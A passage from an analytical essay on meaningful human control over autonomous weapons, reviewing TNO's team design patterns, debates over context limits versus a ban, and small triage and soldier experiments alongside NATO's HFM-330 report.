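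A higher-numbered pattern is more complex but does not necessarily give better control, so designers need a compelling reason to move up. Controlling single actions requires no AI, but goal-based control requires a system that can explain itself, and teaming requires one that understands what its partners know and need. Less direct control also makes it easier for people to evade responsibility. Fast events, the need for radio silence, poor communications and large numbers of machines favour a higher-numbered pattern, while risk and unpredictability favour a lower one.

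Some tasks have both sets of features. In TNO's scenario of drones attacking a compound near refugees, events are fast, the video link fails, and the danger to civilians is hard to predict. The researchers hoped that teaming would eventually combine the advantages of high and low patterns, but when they presented the paper in 2024, they thought control through teaming was "not yet feasible". In their example of teaming, two soldiers wait at the rear of a building while two dog-shaped robots search ahead. One robot finds a hidden compartment, and the other guides the soldiers to a man in a closet.

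They cited a 2023 paper as evidence about language models, so their judgement concerns systems several generations old and does not show what the models of 2026 can do in a team. More capable models would still not meet the whole requirement, because justified trust grows through working together and soldiers would have to build it with each new system.

### Limits on context, or a ban?

If control depends on the people, the machine and the setting together, a weapon may be under control in one place and not in another. In 2023 van Diggelen and colleagues used this point to argue against a general ban on weapons without meaningful human control. An inspector can detect an illegal chemical in a shell but cannot tell whether a robot lacks human control by examining it. A ban could also get soldiers killed if they had to go under fire where a robot could have gone.

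TNO's researchers prefer to restrict autonomy to particular contexts. An army might use armed land robots on open battlefields, for example, but not in cities. A system's *moral operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system, as designed, behaves in a morally acceptable way. A very harmful and unpredictable system may have no such conditions, in which case the restriction amounts to a ban.

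They cite the Goalkeeper gun as an example of a limit that already works. Navies use its autonomous mode only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. These conditions are unusually favourable. Even so, their TNO colleague Schraagen noted in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024) that guns of this type also destroy friendly targets that match the preset criteria.

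By contrast, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* argues that existing autonomous weapons have had limits on their type, duration, area and environment, but that new ones would operate without meaningful human control. Campaigners want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) proposes rules for all weapons that select targets by sensor, but would effectively ban only those that "amount to, or are used as" fully autonomous weapons. The same weapon could therefore be lawful in one use and unlawful in another, much as van Diggelen and colleagues recommend.

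The sharper disagreement is over autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that in May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on these and on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and for regulation of the rest. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has taken a similar position, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). An armed robot that targets people on an open battlefield could meet TNO's limit on context and still fall under the proposed ban. Keeping it out of cities protects civilians but not a wounded or surrendering soldier, whom the law of armed conflict also protects.

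Stop Killer Robots also objects to prior control in general because, once a person has activated the weapon, sensor processing determines who or what it attacks, where and when. Van Diggelen and colleagues would reply that a person who foresaw the situation correctly has already made the decision. That reply is plausible for a missile approaching a ship at sea, but much less so for a human target, whose status can change in a moment.

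### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen goes further and argues that supporters of meaningful human control need not call for a ban. He draws on Herbert Simon's idea that people act rationally only within a simplified model of the world, known as bounded rationality. He argues that machines are likewise autonomous only within simplified models and limits. He distinguishes *platform autonomy*, a weapon's capacity to select and engage targets, from *mission autonomy*, which covers what the weapon should do and within what constraints. He assigns mission autonomy to people, often hundreds of them, from designers to commanders. On this view, a Harpy differs from a guided missile only in degree.

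In the same book, the philosopher Linda Eggert objects that control before activation does not remove the need for control afterwards. Schraagen agrees, but sees little need for later control over a well-tested weapon with sound criteria. He replies that if a weapon selects people for reasons nobody understands, its makers did not test it properly and commanders should not use it.

This makes the argument depend on testing, which Schraagen describes as difficult. Researchers don't know how many scenarios are enough, and a commander may have to use a system that others tested under different conditions. Schraagen also treats face-recognition weapons as a question of control before activation, but Van Diggelen and his co-authors concluded that the operator of such a weapon probably could not foresee enough to be in control.

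Schraagen's comparison of autonomous weapons to self-driving cars is also out of date. He doubted that the feared weapons would ever materialise. Companies had invested more than $100 billion in self-driving cars since 2010, but Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volkswagen had all given up their programmes. Waymo now provides more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By the company's count, its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

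Schraagen's point about edge cases, the unusual situations that a system handles badly, has held up better. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. Its cars can get help from remote staff when they have problems, but in war an enemy can create edge cases on purpose and jam the link to remote staff. Waymo's record therefore supports limiting machines to the settings they handle well, as California has done, but it gives no reason to expect that autonomous weapons won't arrive. Schraagen cites reports that Ukraine had used drones to attack military objects autonomously.

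### Machines that weigh human values

TNO's researchers disagree about whether a machine that weighs values set by people is under human control. Elands and colleagues say it is, because the machine applies a goal function that the legislature and the commander have set. Van Diggelen has been less sure, and in a 2019 NATO seminar talk, *Meaningful Human Control*, listed programming human values into AI under "techno-centrism" and contrasted it with a "collective perspective" built on teamwork.

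The 2023 chapter is more open to artificial moral agents. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that if all the values in a machine's moral model come from people, one might argue that its decisions are indirectly under human control. They add that this may be the only feasible form of control for highly capable machines in complex settings. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, since an artificial moral agent is designed to make moral decisions.

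In their 2025 paper, Van Diggelen and colleagues consider an operator who cannot predict what a slaughterbot will do but trusts its manufacturer and certifiers to have built it morally. They argue that this is not meaningful human control, because the manufacturer and certifiers are too far from the event to know its circumstances. The same objection applies to a legislature that sets the weights of a goal function years before a battle.

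The disagreement is about what it takes to make a decision. Elands and colleagues treat the choice of weights as the decision and the machine's work as calculation, so their machine resembles the torpedo. In van Diggelen's later work, people must also foresee the situations in which the machine will act and understand what it will do in them. A commander can probably meet that standard for a goal function in a simple, predictable setting. But Elands and colleagues intend the function for complex and time-critical situations, where such foresight is hardest.

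## Measuring human control: the experiments and the NATO report

An armed force that buys an autonomous system has to check whether the people who use it will be in control. TNO states on its website that it has a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control. Its published experiments support a more modest claim, since they rely mainly on interviews with small groups. In the most detailed experiment, many participants felt in control while deferring to advice whose origin they had misunderstood.

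### Three measures

In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues proposed three measures for laboratory tests of human-machine teams:

- *Experienced control* is how far people in the team feel in control. Researchers ask them in questionnaires and interviews.
- *Moral ability* is whether the person deciding had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well and to see what was morally at stake. Someone who gives instructions beforehand must be able to predict the moral circumstances accurately enough.
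- *Values evaluation* is whether the team's behaviour matched the person's own moral values. Researchers cannot observe values directly, so they ask team members afterwards whether the team's decisions were ethically appropriate.

Experienced control is the easiest to record, but feeling in control is weak evidence of influence. An operator who approves every recommendation may feel in charge even though the system makes the choices in practice. Conversely, a planner whose limits prevented an unlawful attack may feel that she had no control because she was absent at the time.

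Moral ability is closest to the chapter's definition of meaningful human control, which requires time, information and awareness. Researchers can test part of this ability objectively by pausing a simulation, asking the operator where the civilians are, and comparing the answer with the simulator's record. They have no such record for checking whether the operator understood the moral side of the situation, and van Diggelen and colleagues do not specify how much time or expertise is enough. An operator who is able to decide well may also follow the machine instead of using that ability.

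Values evaluation depends on hindsight. People tend to defend decisions they took part in, and a lucky outcome can make a reckless decision look sound. Because team members judge their own conduct, a team that cared little about nearby civilians could approve of an unlawful attack and still score well.

An earlier set of measures, proposed in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), guards against this by comparing the team's behaviour with written ethical guidelines, such as rules of engagement, as well as with people's own values. The 2023 chapter adds moral ability but leaves out the guidelines. This omission is a loss for weapons, because an outsider can apply the law of armed conflict without asking for the operator's opinion. The two sets are compatible, so a test could use all four measures.

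### The triage experiment

Van der Waa and colleagues, most of them at TNO, explored how people experience control in a simulated hospital during a pandemic. Each participant played a doctor who had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. The hospital had too few beds, and patients grew sicker while they waited. The screen showed each patient's symptoms, general fitness, age, profession and marital status. Participants received medical and ethical guidelines modelled on real Dutch ones and were told to follow their own values where the guidelines gave no clear answer.

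Seven healthcare professionals took part in November 2020, in individual sessions of about two hours. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. They did the task alone and then with a software agent, in three team designs, always in the same order. They thought aloud as they worked and discussed their experience with an interviewer. On average they rated the realism of the task and of its pressures at about 76 out of 100.

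| Design | Who decides | Sense of control | Felt responsible for patients (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The expert, with advice from the agent | High | 4.58 |
| Task allocation | The agent takes routine cases and leaves dilemmas to the expert, who can change the division | Some | 4.16 |
| Supervised autonomy | The agent, using the expert's answers to a questionnaire | None | Lowest, no figure given |

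With decision support, the experts found the work strenuous but felt that they had adequate control and that their decisions matched their values. They took the agent's agreement as confirmation, and many took its disagreement as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten non-experts, who had assigned care to the patients without any shortage of beds. The experts were deferring to people who knew less than they did, and this did not show in their reports of control. Van der Waa and colleagues do not say how many decisions changed as a result.

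A Radboud University thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), tested the same design more directly. Participants did pandemic triage with unexplained advice from either a biased or an unbiased agent. They did not resist the agent's bias or correct for it in the team's results. This is a problem for TNO's second answer, because with decision support a person makes every decision. In 2023, van der Waa's co-author van Diggelen and his colleagues ruled out autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Read strictly, that would exclude all advice, yet they also recommended decision support.

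### What the agent counted as a dilemma

For the other two designs, the researchers gave the agent a scoring rule. Severe symptoms scored 3 points, average symptoms 2 and mild symptoms 1. The expert then answered four questions about whether to give priority by age, profession, gender or having children. Each priority added 0.25 to the score of patients who fitted it and subtracted 0.25 from the others. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home.

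Suppose an expert favours people under 60, medical staff and parents. A severely ill 70-year-old who fits none of these groups scores 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and goes to the ward. A 40-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms scores 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 and goes to intensive care. Most people would call that a moral decision, but in the task-allocation design the agent could make it alone. It passed a case to the expert only when two patients had the same score and one bed remained. The expert had arguably already made the decision by answering the questionnaire, but someone who ticks three boxes probably does not foresee that together they can outweigh a whole grade of illness.

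Technical problems kept one expert from trying task allocation, although the paper describes the reactions of seven. Five reportedly struggled to keep an overview. The agent used up beds that they might need, so they felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own. The other two relied on the agent because it had followed their answers to the questionnaire, and so had more time for their own patients. All valued the option to overrule it, but two left patients with the agent without reading its explanations because that took too long, and one deliberately did so to get those patients treated sooner. The option to intervene thus increased the sense of control even when people had little time to use it.

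Every expert felt uncomfortable with supervised autonomy, mainly because they could not overrule the agent. Four said the pace left them unmotivated to supervise. None felt that the questionnaire had given them control, even when they could see the agent following their answers. This result is relevant to TNO's goal function, because there too people state their values beforehand and a machine applies them.

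The result is weaker evidence against that approach than it first appears. Supervised autonomy is supposed to let people watch the agent, revise their answers and send it back to work. In the experiment the agent reused the answers from the previous round, so the experts never tried this form of control. The agent also resolved ties by giving the last bed to the first patient, a rule that the questionnaire did not cover. A commander who had tested and corrected a goal function over several exercises might both have and feel more control than these experts did. The lack of motivation would still be a problem, because a supervisor who feels no responsibility is unlikely to notice when the machine goes wrong.

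### Explanations that nobody had time to read

The agent gave three kinds of explanation to help people judge when to trust it: how often it had been right in similar cases, which features of a patient had counted most, and why it preferred one kind of care to another. The experts seldom used them. They found the text too slow to read, and several suggested visual explanations instead. One expert said of supervised autonomy, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." In that design, the experts felt they learned more by watching what the agent did.

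After the task the participants were more positive. All of them called the explanations useful in principle, and they rated the types of explanation 3.38 out of 5 on average for decision support. Van der Waa and colleagues recognised that people who trust a machine too much see no need to read the explanations meant to correct that trust, a problem that better wording would not solve. The researchers suggest an agent that monitors the person's workload and adjusts what it explains and when. That could help, but the person would then also depend on the machine to determine when they need information.

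The study's small size and single task limit what it can establish about the three designs. Because the order never changed, practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. The gap between 4.58 and 4.16 is too small to mean much with so few people. The preferences are also uncertain, because the paper states at different points that three experts preferred decision support, that five ranked it first, and that all seven preferred it. The questionnaire on control had eight statements about matters such as time pressure, discomfort and responsibility, but none asked directly whether the person felt in control. Van der Waa and colleagues used it to start conversations and did not present it as a validated scale, so it falls well short of a test that could certify a weapon.

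### Soldiers and robot dogs

The 2023 chapter reports another exploratory study, with eight soldiers. Van Diggelen and colleagues had them walk through a mission in a fictional country, using a treadmill in a virtual-reality laboratory. An explosion has hit a block of flats, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots with cameras, heat sensors and microphones. The robots have the abilities that the researchers expected such robots to have in about eight years.

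The robots carried no weapons, because the Dutch Ministry of Defence did not envisage arming them. They also had no model of morality, so that any moral problems would become apparent and the soldiers would have to deal with them. The researchers were interested in situations such as house searches, triage of victims, and robots that were out of sight or had lost their connection.

Some soldiers said that human control was important but should not increase their workload, for instance by making them approve many of the robot's actions. Others felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Soldiers also found it hard to tell whether a robot they saw was friendly or hostile. In response, the researchers required the next version to reduce communication and make soldiers more aware of where the robots are and what they are doing. These requirements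 conflict, because a robot has to communicate for soldiers to know what it is doing. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest giving more instructions beforehand to reduce communication. But the soldiers also pointed out that missions seldom go to plan, and wanted robots that could adapt their instructions to events.

A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop on values. They wanted robots to play a supporting role and people to remain responsible, especially in triage. One soldier would always put care before speed. Another accepted some risk to his own troops for the sake of civilians, reasoning that troops who wanted to avoid all risk could have stayed at home. The soldiers saw trust as a condition for control. They expected it to grow slowly, through training and experience on the job, and to disappear quickly after a failure.

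The soldiers' practical observations are probably as useful as the list of values. A robot with its camera 70 centimetres above the ground may miss a victim whom a standing soldier would see. An enemy who spots the robot also learns that soldiers are near. But the workshop covered only what the soldiers valued, not whether a team's decisions had lived up to those values, so it was not a values evaluation as the chapter defines it. It also included only soldiers, although the chapter recommends involving ethicists and representatives of civilians when analysing moral risks. Residents whose homes the robots enter might have ranked privacy differently.

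### From rescue work to weapons

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, considers robots whose degree of autonomy can change. Neerincx also works at TNO. Variable autonomy raises the same question as task allocation in the triage experiment, which is who should take which decision as the situation develops.

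Triage, rescue and firefighting resemble combat in their time pressure, incomplete information and risk to life, but their purpose is different. A rescue team tries to help everyone it finds, whereas a weapon's crew means to harm some people and spare others, and its targets will try to deceive it, for example by disguising themselves as civilians. Nobody can reverse a strike, whereas a doctor can often move a patient whose condition has been misjudged. The triage simulation also displayed recoveries and deaths as they occurred, while a weapon's operator may never learn who was inside a building. The soldiers' scenario is closer to combat because it includes possible attackers, but its robots are unarmed and so cannot kill the wrong person.

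For these reasons, bad results apply to weapons better than good ones do. If professionals lose track of patients when a machine shares the work, operators who face jamming and deception may well have similar trouble, although training could reduce it. A design that works in triage has passed an easier test, so to support its use in a weapon, researchers would need to run trials in which an opponent misleads the team, and compare the team's decisions with the law as well as with its members' opinions.

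### The NATO groups

Van Diggelen has also chaired several NATO groups on meaningful human control. NATO's work on the subject began with an exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, which reported in 2019. According to van der Waa and colleagues, the team held that people must be able to make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. TNO's measure of moral ability also includes information and time. A workshop followed, with a report in June 2023. A larger task group, HFM-330, worked on the subject for about four years.

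NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) released the task group's report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, on 14 January 2026, though it is dated December 2025. The report classifies control by whether people exercise it in real time or beforehand, alone or with others, and directly or indirectly. These distinctions are close to the three design choices in TNO's team design patterns. The report also distinguishes between planning and search algorithms, deep learning, and generative AI. Its scenarios include an armed ground robot in a tunnel, which is closer to the original problem of controlling autonomous weapons than the laboratory studies are.

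The group identified 17 possible methods for securing human control. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, they include technical design practices, measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. The methods are not interchangeable. Design practices and training are ways to obtain control, but a force could follow every design guideline and train all its operators without learning whether they can keep up with the machine. Measures of situation awareness help to check this.

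The report uses a "holistic bowtie model" to show how the methods relate. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), which van Diggelen co-authored, had presented the model earlier. The model is a map in the shape of a bow tie that connects a person and a machine with the organisations, societies and global environment around them. It is a reminder to designers to look beyond the operator's screen and consider, for example, a commander's orders or a law that limits the machine's use. But it does not indicate how much control is enough, or whether strong control at one level can make up for weak control at another, a question that is decisive for a weapon an operator cannot recall.

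The task group concluded that no universal solution exists. In its view, control depends on people, technology and organisations together and needs attention throughout a system's life, and the people concerned should take part in the design from an early stage. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* says the group hopes its methods will form a basis for further research. That is a reasonable aim for a catalogue of methods, but it does not give procurement officials a minimum standard for judging whether a system is acceptable.

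NATO STO's published summary of a symposium on human control in information warfare similarly calls for "robust evaluation metrics". *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the same symposium, builds on the task group's work. It notes that the reasons for human involvement vary with the system and its use, and include performance, resilience, safety and legality. "Involvement" is a weaker term than "control", since a person can take part in a process without being able to change its result.

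Agreement on a metric is difficult partly because experts think about human control in different ways. For *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025), Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince interviewed twelve experts from fields including the military, engineering, philosophy and human factors. They showed the experts eight examples of human-AI systems, three at a time, and asked which two were alike and how the third differed. The answers concerned autonomy, moral sensitivity, destructiveness and the interaction between people and machines. The experts found some systems more alike than others, but gave very different reasons for the resemblance. The researchers used the answers to draw up a shared vocabulary and a map of design options. A single score for human control would also require the experts to agree on how much weight to give each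 feature they mentioned.
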